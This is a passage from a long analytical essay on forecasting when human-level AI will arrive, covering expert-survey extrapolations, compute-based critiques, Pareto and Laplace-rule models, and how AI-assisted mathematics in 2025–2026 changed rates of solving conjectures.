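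Newcomers and veterans could instead have given almost the same percentage for very different lengths of time. A researcher with five years in an area who answers 15% produces the newcomers' median of 24 years. One with twelve years who answers 12% comes close to the median of the group with ten years or more, and one with twenty years who answers 12% matches the veterans' median. These are only examples, worked backwards from the dates, because AI Impacts did not publish typical percentages for each group.

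Faster recent progress could not fully explain such answers. Suppose the newcomer and the veteran worked in the same area. The newcomer estimated that the area had covered 15% of the distance remaining in 2011, and the veteran estimated 12% of the distance remaining in 1996. If both were right, the area must have moved slightly backwards between 1996 and 2011. Machine learning advanced during those years, though more slowly.

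A simpler possibility is that many people answer 10% or 15% to mean "some progress, but a long way to go", without adjusting much for how long they have worked in the field. The formula would then give later dates to people with longer careers, whatever they believed about the future.

Answers to the survey's direct questions about dates support this. Grace and colleagues found that seniority, measured in years since starting a PhD, did not predict when people expected human-level AI. The 2023 survey also found no significant effect of time in the field. If newcomers were generally more excited about AI, they should have given earlier dates too. Where people had studied as undergraduates mattered far more. In 2016, respondents from Asia gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years.

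Experience can't explain the whole gap between the two surveys, because even the eight veterans' median was 230 years earlier than the median of Hanson's sample. The surveys covered different subfields. Hanson's included analogies and knowledge representation, which were missing from the 2016 answers, and machine learning was the part of AI doing best. Some of the gap could also be chance, since one group had eight people and the other about 15.

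In the 2016 survey, respondents' subfields had a fairly small effect on their answers, but in a surprising direction. People who named machine learning as a whole gave answers that implied human level would arrive 12 years earlier than people who named a narrower area. If "human level" for machine learning means human level at everything machine learning researchers study, the whole field should reach it last.

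### The same survey's direct questions about dates

The survey's designers treated the fraction question as one of three ways to ask when human-level AI would arrive. They asked most respondents directly about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as being achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061.

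AI Impacts pointed out that people who were asked for the year with a 50% chance gave a median of 2056, the same date it got from the fractions. The match is less impressive than it looks because the fraction question is about the median area reaching roughly human ability, which should happen well before machines beat people at every task. The match also disappears when respondents are split by experience, since the fractions then give dates from 2044 to 2162.

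The third version of the question asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The average curve reached 50% in 2138, 77 years after the date for every task. The date for occupations should not be later, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every job.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, suggested several reasons for the gap:

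- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Some people may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations, but not when they read about tasks.
- Some may have answered when companies would adopt the machines, though the question was about when the machines would be possible.
- The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last jobs that machines would be able to do.

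The last reason resembles Hanson's argument that people give early dates for AI in general and become more cautious when they think about concrete problems. But the fraction question is also concrete, because it asks about researchers' own areas, and it produced nearly the same date as the abstract question about tasks, so thinking about one's own work does not always lead to a later forecast.

Even rewording the question in a way that should make no difference changed the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The second group's forecasts were consistently later. In 2023 the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second.

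The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, argued that people without a settled opinion make one up when asked, so the wording of a question can greatly change their answers. He compared the survey with a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". Most of the researchers surveyed had spent their careers on topics such as computer vision or robot arms, and many had probably never estimated when human-level AI would arrive.

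The answers to two versions of the same question differed by 77 years, which is more than most of the differences that people use these surveys to study. They still have some value, because a group that answers the same question every few years can show which way opinion is moving. But the gap is a good reason not to treat 2061, 2138 or 2056 as the date experts believe in. The fraction question was supposed to avoid this problem by asking about the past, but only the stretch from A to B is in the past, and respondents had to imagine C.

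### The later rounds

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost identical questions. The 2022 round had 738 respondents. In 2023 the team invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 replied.

| Round | 10% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
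| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median forecast for when machines could do every task barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. The forecast for every occupation moved 26 years later, then 48 years earlier. The two forecasts were always at least 69 years apart.

The 2022 questionnaire repeated the fraction question word for word, but AI Impacts' summary of the results, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), gives no figure for it. The 2023 round probably included it too, since its questions were nearly the same, but Grace and colleagues reported only how respondents compared progress in the two halves of their careers. Most again said that progress had sped up. The extrapolation from 2016 is therefore still the only large one, though anyone could repeat it for 2022 because AI Impacts released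 the anonymised answers.

Repeating the question would help separate the explanations. If the typical answer were still near 10% or 15% after six years of rapid progress, people's answers were probably not measuring much, but a sharp rise would make the question look more useful.

The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, which are easier to check. Alexander scored the 32 milestones from 2016 and found that the experts had been too early on six and too late on six, which looked excellent. The 2022 group did far worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than its median forecast, eight of them so early that the experts had given them less than a 10% chance. Some had already happened by the time of the survey. The 2022 group expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a program had beaten top professionals in 2019.

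Alexander's explanation was that experts tend to say a hard problem is the same number of years away whenever someone asks. From 2016 to 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between not moving and moving the full six years. This habit caused little error in 2016, when many of the milestones really were about six years away, but by 2022 some were only months away. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the experts had predicted were four to ten years away.

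Grace led a fourth round in 2024, and in 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey described the results as "coming soon". The December 2024 survey that Todd scored is probably this round, since it had the same kind of respondents and a similar question about famous unsolved math problems. The median forecast was that AI would solve one in about 30 years, compared with 27 in the 2023 round.

Smaller expert panels have made the same kind of mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent batch of those problems.

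The milestones also show why point C is so hard to place. In 2016 the respondents expected AI to fold laundry as well as a shop worker in about six years and to prove publishable theorems routinely in about 43. By late 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, while forecasters were still discussing whether robots would fold laundry at human speed by 2027. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which experts expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order. If researchers cannot tell which of two tasks AI will manage first, their estimates of an area's remaining progress are unlikely to be accurate to within a few percentage points. At the low percentages typical of these surveys, a few points can change the forecast by decades.

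## How much computing power the constant-rate forecasts implied

Hanson's forecast assumed that AI would keep advancing at the pace of the previous twenty years. In 2021 Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, worked out how much computing power that would take. He based his argument on interviews with Carl Shulman, an associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Past progress had come while the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in twenty years. For progress to continue at the same pace for the next few centuries, computing power would have to keep growing just as fast, reaching an absurdly large total. Xu sent Hanson a draft but got no reply.

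### A tenth of the way to $10 billion

Xu started with an example about savings. One dollar growing at 10% a year takes about 241 years to become $10 billion. It takes 217 years to reach the first $1 billion, and the other $9 billion arrives in the last 24. A saver who assumed that every billion would take as long as the first would expect to wait 2,174 years, about nine times the actual time.

The saver would get a better estimate by counting factors of ten. Going from $1 to $10 billion takes ten of them, so someone with $10 is a tenth of the way there. Getting to $10 takes about 24 years, so getting to $10 billion takes about 240.

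An expert who says that AI has covered 5% of the distance to human level may or may not be measuring that distance in factors of ten of computing power. Hanson's formula works only if they are, in which case every thousandfold increase in computing power covers the same share of the distance.

### From 372 years to 10^76 operations

Xu extended two trends over the 372 years that Hanson's sample implied. The world economy had grown about 3.5% a year, and continued growth at that rate would let people spend about 10^5 times as much on a single training run. The price of computing had fallen tenfold every 7.7 years, so it would fall tenfold 48 more times. Together, these trends would give the largest training run 10^53 times as much computing power. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train, so the forecast implied a training run of 10^76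 FLOP.

Xu chose cautious trends, in which computing power grows about 800-fold every twenty years, slightly less than the thousandfold growth he started from. The trends also leave out the rising share of the economy spent on AI.

He did the same for the 142 years implied by the most experienced respondents in the 2016 survey and got 10^43 FLOP. The first two rows of the table show his method applied to other groups in that survey.

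| Group | Years left from 2020 | Growth in computing power | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, all | 36 | 10^5 | 10^28 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more in their area | 86 | 10^12 | 10^35 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 142 | 10^20 | 10^43 |
| Hanson's sample | 372 | 10^53 | 10^76 |

The first row looks affordable, but Xu thought the forecasts of a few decades had a similar problem. Most people in the 2016 survey had joined the field recently, when computing power for the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year because companies were spending much more. Thirty more years at that rate would multiply it by 10^30, which no company or government could pay for.

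### Evolution and the limits of physics

Evolution, which produced human intelligence without a designer, is the best comparison for these numbers. Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history performed about 10^41 FLOP. The training run that Hanson's sample implies is 10^35 times larger. Even the 142-year forecast implies about a hundred times as much computing as her estimate for evolution, although engineers can plan ahead and copy ideas from the brain.

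The comparison has two weak points. Cotra's figure covers the animals' brains but not the world they lived in, so rerunning evolution on a computer would take more computing power. Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence did evolve, so the fact that it evolved here does not prove that 10^41 FLOP is usually enough. Xu doubted that luck had made evolving intelligence look much easier than it is, partly because evolution had produced similar abilities separately in different lineages. Luck would also have to account for an enormous gap, a factor of 10^35.

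Landauer's principle sets another limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts this limit at roughly 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. At that efficiency, all the sunlight that has ever reached Earth would power a little under 10^54 FLOP.

Forethought, a research organisation, also estimates that chip production could grow about 10^5 times with energy captured on Earth, and another 10^9 times with all the energy the sun emits. Together with better efficiency, that puts the limit on growth at about 10^20 times. Hanson's sample would require 10^53, and the 142-year forecast alone would reach the limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could raise the limit, but nobody has built it at a useful scale.

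The physical limit alone does not show that the forecast is too long. If progress depends on computing power and computing power stops growing, human-level AI might come later than 2392, or never. Xu's argument that the forecast is too long therefore also relies on evolution. Since evolution produced human intelligence with about 10^41 FLOP, he concluded that AI would not need 10^76.

### Why the last stretch looks so short

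Xu concluded that experts' sense of progress speeds up as computing power grows, so the last few tenfold increases count for much more than the early ones. He gave the example of chimpanzees, whose brains are more than a tenth the size of ours and which appeared after more than 99% of the time that evolution took to produce people. Yet most experts would probably say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was far less than 90% of the way to human level.

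Hanson's formula would have failed badly if applied to evolution. Suppose an observer had watched animals with nervous systems evolve for 600 million years, up to the last common ancestor of chimpanzees and people, and judged that they had covered 20% of the distance to human intelligence. At a constant pace, the rest would have taken another 2,400 million years, but it took about seven million.

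Brain size cannot explain all of the difference between chimpanzees and people, because part of it comes from language and culture, which let each generation build on the last. But language and culture also came very late, so this does not support the constant-pace forecast.

Xu's argument is a good reason to reject the 372-year forecast, but it does not provide a better one. The typical answer in Hanson's sample was 5% progress toward human-level AI in twenty years. The remaining 95% would take 380 years at a constant pace, but about 68 if the pace doubles every twenty years. If progress is proportional to computing power, human-level AI needs only twenty times more of it. At a thousandfold growth every twenty years, that would take about nine years.

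An expert who answered in 2012 could therefore have meant anything from 2021 to 2392. The chimpanzee example suggests that the true answer is well below 380 years, but not how far below. Xu also pointed out that a late speed-up in progress fits the surveys' reports of faster recent progress and the much earlier dates people gave when asked directly.

### If ideas were the bottleneck

The most obvious reply to Xu is that computing power was never the obstacle. McCarthy and Russell believed that nobody would know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computers. If they were right, a forecast of 372 years estimates how long the thinking will take, and the number of operations per training run does not matter.

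This reply has a weakness, because the number of researchers had also been growing. If their number doubled every ten years, keeping up the pace for 372 years would take more than 100 billion times as many researchers. Whichever resource drives progress, a constant-rate forecast assumes that it keeps growing as it did before. But the comparison with evolution has less force here, because evolution shows how much computing can produce intelligence by trial and error, not how long people will take to understand intelligence.

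Hanson could not easily use this reply, because he had argued that better algorithms mostly follow from better hardware. In his account, researchers always have plenty of decent ideas, but most are hard to explore on slow computers. Faster machines let them try more, and some turn out to be improvements. He also measured the remaining work by economic growth. He estimated that three centuries of AI progress would take about twenty doublings of the world economy, and would pass quickly if the economy began to double every month. Measuring progress this way assumes that it depends on resources rather than elapsed time, which is the assumption Xu needed.

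### The training runs of 2026

Companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov commented there that "most" could leave out the biggest models, and used 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a possible figure for one of them.

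This allows a rough test of the constant rate. Computing power per training run grew at most about a thousandfold from GPT-3 to the Claude models of 2026. By the typical answer in Hanson's sample, that should have covered about 5% of the distance to human level. In those six years, language models went from often failing to multiply two-digit numbers to proving famous open conjectures. Robots have advanced much less, but for language, mathematics and programming, 5% is far too low, and a constant rate per thousandfold increase is clearly wrong.

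Progress has also sped up on other measures. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI abilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, with the change coming around April 2024. Epoch AI's later study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

The size of any such acceleration depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say that one model's improvement was twice another's. The objection also applies to the surveys, since "10% of the way" has no fixed meaning without such a scale. It applies less to Xu's argument, because he compared the computing power needed to reach human intelligence and did not have to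 measure the steps in between.

### Algorithms or computing power

Xu was right about the pace, but the 2026 figures fit poorly with his focus on computing power. Kaplan wrote that the recent growth in abilities had come mostly from better algorithms. His clearest evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after this stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

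This partly supports McCarthy's and Russell's view that AI needed new ideas, although companies found these methods within a few years.

Better algorithms also make Hanson's constant rate look worse. Xu counted only cheaper computers and a richer world. If algorithms had also halved the computing power needed for a given result every two years, another 372 years would add a factor of 10^56. Recent progress has been much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability falls between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on the method of averaging. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% chance of between 2-fold and 200-fold. These figures are for matching a level that somebody has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

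Not everyone gives algorithms most of the credit for AI progress, which Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes as "dominated by scale". Part of the disagreement is about which uses of computing power to count, since companies need a great deal of it for experiments as well as training runs. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure grew about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of this presumably pays for serving customers, but a company can also run many more experiments without making its individual training runs much larger, and so find better algorithms.

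This is close to what Hanson said about algorithms and hardware. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the relationship with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. By this formula, doubling the computing power for experiments speeds up progress by about 37%, and doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress.

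Some algorithms also bring large gains only when run with a lot of computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a network works on each piece of text. In the example, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who tried it at the smaller scale could reasonably have dropped it. Improvements that seem to come from ideas alone can therefore depend on earlier growth in hardware.

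If Hanson was right about the link, his forecast of centuries becomes harder to defend, because spending on computers has grown far faster than in the decades his experts described. AI now also does some of the research. METR judged that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic would have bought more computing power to match its more productive researchers. Outsiders cannot easily settle this disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

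## The 2013 Pareto model and the record of solved mathematical conjectures

Hanson's forecast assumed that AI advances at a steady pace that experts can estimate. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, assumed almost nothing about the pace. Benja Fallenstein was a research associate at MIRI, and Alex Mennen was a student at the University of California, Berkeley. They asked what a forecaster can conclude from little more than the fact that people had tried and failed to build human-level AI for about 60 years.

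### Predicting when a real forecast becomes possible

MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), which announced Fallenstein and Mennen's work, says they wanted to predict when researchers would get a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI would arrive. They compared this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway, not when it will take off.

Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between insight and grind helps explain why the model forecasts the start of taxiing rather than AGI itself. Researchers can't schedule the work until they know what is missing. After that, much of the rest is grind, and ordinary project planning applies. AGI would normally come some time after taxiing starts, so the model's dates should be earlier than dates for AGI.

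The drawback is that people can disagree about whether the taxiing has begun. In 2026 Hassabis and Russell disagreed so much about how close AGI was that at least one of them must have lacked a clear idea of how much work remained.

### Three arguments for a Pareto distribution

Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of still waiting at time t is (t₀/t)^α, where t₀ is the time already waited and α is an exponent. A smaller α gives the distribution a heavier tail. With t₀ = 60 years and α = 1, the chance of still waiting is two thirds at year 90 and one half at year 120. Fallenstein and Mennen argued for this distribution using dimensional analysis, the theory of stable distributions and Laplace's rule of succession.

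Dimensional analysis relies on the fact that a correct formula cannot depend on the choice of units. If the forecaster knows only the time already waited, t₀, the chance of still waiting at time t must be the same in months as in years, so it can depend only on the ratio t/t₀ and can be written g(t/t₀). After 60 years of waiting, the chance of still waiting at year 180 is g(3). It also equals the chance of still waiting at year 120, g(2), times the chance of then waiting until year 180, g(1.5). The only smooth functions that satisfy g(2) × g(1.5) = g(3), and the same relation for every other pair of ratios, are powers of the ratio, which give the Pareto distribution. This argument does not determine the exponent, and it fails if the forecaster knows any other relevant length of time, such as how long computing takes to become ten times cheaper.

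The argument from stable distributions treats the wait for AGI as the sum of many independent waits. Such a sum usually approaches a bell curve, but if very long waits are common enough, it approaches another "stable" distribution, whose tail falls off as a power of time, like the Pareto's. One delay can then last longer than all the others combined. The argument supports a Pareto tail for AGI only if the waits for the separate steps already have heavy tails. With many small steps and exponential waits, as Hanson imagined, the total would probably be close to its average.

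Laplace's rule is the most informative argument because it shows where the heavy tail comes from. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white, and putting each ball back. If every mixture is initially equally likely and the first n balls are all white, the chance that the next one is black is 1/(n + 2). A forecaster can treat each year of AI research without success as a white ball.

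*Survival Times and Probabilities*, a note on how long a web service is likely to last, derives a version of the rule for continuous time:

1. Suppose success has a constant hazard rate of a per year. The chance of no success in y years is e^(−ay).
2. The forecaster does not know a, and starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely.
3. After y years without success, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each rate by the chance that it would have produced such a wait. Scaled so that the weights add up to 1, they become y·e^(−ay). The average rate is now 1/y.
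4. At any given rate, the chance of waiting at least another x years is e^(−ax). Averaging this over all the rates, with the weights from step 3, gives y/(y + x).

The result is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. After 60 years without success, the average rate is 1/60, or about 1.7% a year, and the chance of waiting at least another x years is 60/(60 + x).

Step 3 matters most. Suppose only two rates were possible, 10% a year and 1% a year, and both were equally likely at the start. The chance of waiting at least 60 years is about 0.25% at the higher rate and 55% at the lower one. After such a wait, the forecaster should favour the lower rate by more than 200 to 1.

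### How much depends on the starting assumptions

Laplace's original rule gives different answers for different units of time, a problem that Sevilla and Erdil (2022) also set out to correct in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. If each decade counts as one trial, 60 years of failure make six trials, and the chance of success in the next decade is 1/8, or 12.5%. If each year counts as a trial, the chance is 14.1%. The continuous version gives 10/70, or 14.3%, whatever the unit.

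The difference is small after 60 years but very large at the beginning. Before any trials, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first one, even if that trial lasts only a day. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* uses AGI as an example of how the rule typically overestimates the chance of events that have never happened. Tom Davidson's later forecast for Open Philanthropy also started from Laplace's rule, so it had the same problem.

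A forecaster who thinks AI is hard can start with more weight on low rates. In the derivation from *Survival Times and Probabilities*, one natural way to do this has the same effect as adding to the years already waited. A sceptic whose doubts are equivalent to 40 extra years would have a median of 100 more years instead of 60. A forecaster who gives each rate a weight proportional to its size gets an exponent of 2 and a median of only about 25 more years.

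AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) gives Fallenstein and Mennen's median as about 60 years, depending on the exact distribution. That figure comes almost entirely from the 60 years that had passed since the field began. Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop would barely change it, but counting from a much later date would shorten it a lot. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting when the event first becomes much more likely. If slow computers held AI back until about 1990, as Moravec thought, then only 23 years counted by 2013, and the median was 23 more years.

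### Known and unknown hazard rates

The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things, such as books in print, to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord showed that the effect appears even when the hazard rate is constant, as long as the rate is unknown, though many people had thought the rate had to fall over time.

His example was a radioactive atom of an unknown type. The atom does not become more stable as it ages, but the longer it lasts, the more likely it is to be of a stable type, and the longer an observer should expect it to last from then on. By the same reasoning, sixty years of failure to build AGI are evidence that the problem was hard all along, even though the failures did not make it harder.

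Ord also pointed out that people use two incompatible versions of the rule that the future will be as long as the past. If the average remaining wait always equals the time already waited, the exponent is 2. If the median remaining wait always equals the time already waited, the exponent is 1 and the average wait is infinite. The average can be infinite even if AGI will eventually come, because the forecaster gives a little weight to rates very close to zero, and the extremely long waits at those rates dominate the average.

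*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of AI that speeds up its own development. Chance events within the model produce only an exponential tail, but uncertainty about how strongly progress speeds up further progress adds a Pareto tail and makes the average wait infinite. In an illustrative calculation that assumes the process does run away, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. Doubling the time roughly halves the chance, as in a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.

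Two of Ord's conditions cause problems for a Pareto forecast of AGI. One is that the forecaster must allow for a rate as low as zero. If the forecaster is sure the rate is at least 1% a year, the tail eventually becomes exponential, and the median remaining wait after 60 years without AGI drops from 60 years to about 29.

Ord found that the heavy tail also depends on how the rate changes. It survives if the rate rises as a power of time, but disappears if the rate rises exponentially. Resources for AI research have grown exponentially for decades. If the yearly chance of success grew 4% a year along with them, and only its starting level was unknown, the median wait after 60 years without success would be about 16 more years. This is a serious weakness in the model, because a forecaster in 2013 could easily have known that research effort was growing.

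### Why a heavy tail still leaves a large chance of success soon

MIRI reported that a Pareto distribution should make people put much more emphasis on short-term strategies for making AGI safe than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. People often associate a heavy tail with a late forecast, which would suggest the opposite emphasis.

The table compares three forecasts made in 2013 with a median 60 years away. The bell curve's standard deviation of 20 years is only illustrative.

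| Years from 2013 | Pareto, exponent 1 | Known constant hazard | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 30 | 33% | 29% | 7% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 120 | 67% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 600 | 91% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

All three forecasts put half the probability in the first 60 years, but they spread it differently. The bell curve concentrates it around year 60, leaving very little for the first decade. Under the Pareto distribution, the chance per year is highest at the start and then falls, because the forecaster has not ruled out fairly high rates, and if one of them is correct, success will probably come soon.

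A comparison with a bell curve slightly overstates the Pareto model's advantage. An exponential model, which assumes a known constant hazard, gives nearly the same chances for the first 30 years. The two forecasts differ greatly only after a century or more.

The Pareto forecast gave about an 18% chance that the taxiing would start by the end of 2026. Anyone who believes it has started can count this as a modest success for the model. For anyone who believes it has not, the model's median moves from 2073 to 2099, because the wait has grown from 60 years to 73. The model takes no account of progress, so its forecast is unaffected by the arrival of large language models and their first major mathematical results during those 13 years. Fallenstein and Mennen themselves stressed that the evidence behind the model was weak.

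### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

A forecaster with a record of similar problems could use it to estimate the hazard rate instead of treating every rate as equally likely. AI Impacts looked for such a record in mathematics. Its staff collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, noted when each was posed and settled, and updated the list in 2020. Bergal reported the results in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*.

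Many of the conjectures were still open, so nobody knew their full waiting times. Leaving them out would have made conjectures look easier than they are. The team used the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. If 100 conjectures are still open after ten years and mathematicians settle five in the eleventh, the chance of staying open through that year is 95%. Multiplying these chances for every year up to a given year gives the share of conjectures still open at the end of it. A conjecture posed 30 years ago that is still open counts in the first 30 of these calculations and then drops out.

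An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the results closely. This half-life corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year, or 6% a decade, and an average wait of about 169 years.

Bergal warned that the list could be biased. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has settled it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. But conjectures may also become famous because they are unusually hard, which would make the estimate too long. Recently settled conjectures may also be easier to remember. The last stretch of the curve depends on very few cases. The team left the final point, at 750 years, out of the fit because the share still open was zero, which has no logarithm.

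The close fit is surprising, because conjectures surely differ in difficulty. Mathematicians should settle the easier ones first, so the rate at which they solve the remaining ones should fall with time, much as the decay rate does for Ord's mixture of unstable and stable atoms. Growth in the number of mathematicians and the power of their methods over the same centuries may have happened to offset this fall, which would explain the steady rate of 6% a decade.

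The Millennium Prize problems provide a small independent check. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous open problems in 2000, before anyone knew which would be solved. At 6% a decade, we would expect mathematicians to solve about one of the seven in the next 25 years, and they solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Seven problems are too few to pin down the half-life, but the result is consistent with AI Impacts' estimate.

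### Whether AI's missing ideas are like conjectures

Bergal claimed only that the record is useful "to the extent that" open theoretical problems in AI resemble mathematical ones. One important similarity is that both kinds of problem can be solved suddenly. The online discussion *Will AGI surprise the world?* includes the argument that AGI might appear without warning, because mathematicians sometimes prove important theorems suddenly after decades of failed attempts. A conjecture can look as far from a proof the year before someone proves it as it did in earlier years.

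A conjecture has an exact statement that only a proof or a disproof can settle, whereas AI's missing ideas have no agreed statement and researchers can sometimes do without them. Language models, for example, learned to program without the discovery that Brooks thought was necessary. Mathematicians can't work around a conjecture in the same way, because they want to know whether that particular statement is true.

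The wait also depends on how many ideas are missing. If human-level AI needed one idea as hard as a typical famous conjecture, the median wait would be 117 years. If it needed five, and researchers worked on all of them at once, the median would be about 345 years. These waits are long because the list contains only famous conjectures, and researchers solve most problems in mathematics and AI too quickly for anyone to write a Wikipedia article about them.

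### How AI changed the rate

The Riemann hypothesis, Armstrong and Sotala's example of an unpredictable insight, was 153 years old in 2012. The 117-year half-life and the Pareto formula for an unknown rate both gave it about an 8% chance of being proved by the end of 2026. The AI-assisted proof came in November 2026.

An event with an 8% chance is not very surprising by itself, but two months earlier OpenAI had published a solution to another Millennium Prize problem. Six of the seven were open at the start of 2026. If each had a 6% chance of being solved per decade, the chance of two or more being solved in the same year was about one in 2,000, so the rate had almost certainly risen.

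Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* begins its account in July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Mathematicians then began to use the models on open questions, which, unlike contest problems, have no known answers.

Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, works on optimisation, the mathematics of finding the lowest or highest value of a function. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov invented a faster way to move step by step towards the lowest point, but he could not prove that it always settles there rather than overshooting and swinging around that point for ever. Ryu had tried to answer this question a few times before he tried again with ChatGPT in October 2025. ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs with useful steps in them, so he kept the correct parts, fed them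 back and asked again. After about 12 hours of work over three days he had proved a simplified version. A few days later he proved that Nesterov's method does settle down, which had been an open question for 42 years.

Ryu's story shows how AI can raise the rate by letting mathematicians make many more attempts in the same time. Checking an attempt is easier than inventing one. Two university mathematicians and two from Google DeepMind tried the company's system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in a few months. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, estimated that an expert might have needed a few months for any one of these results, while the system took a day or two. The team also reported the failures, which makes the system's success rate easier to interpret than a single success.

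In February 2026, mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, made up of ten research-level questions unlikely to be in AI models' training data. Within a week, AI models had solved more than half of them, with varying amounts of human help. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that the models' successes were scattered among many unreported failures. Quanta Magazine judged at the time that no single result was a world-beating breakthrough. The Millennium Prize solution and the Riemann proof followed later that year.

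A hazard rate of 6% a decade describes how often mathematicians solved hard problems over the past few centuries, given how many of them there were and the training and tools they had. It is not a fixed property of the problems. A forecaster who applied it to AI's missing ideas would have assumed that the researchers looking for them would never get much better tools.

The new rate for mathematics does not apply directly to AI research either. A computer can check a proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. To learn whether a new training method works, researchers often have to run an expensive experiment, and computing power limits how many they can run. AI may therefore speed up the search for the missing ideas much less than it has the search for proofs.

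### The case for a memoryless forecast in 2025

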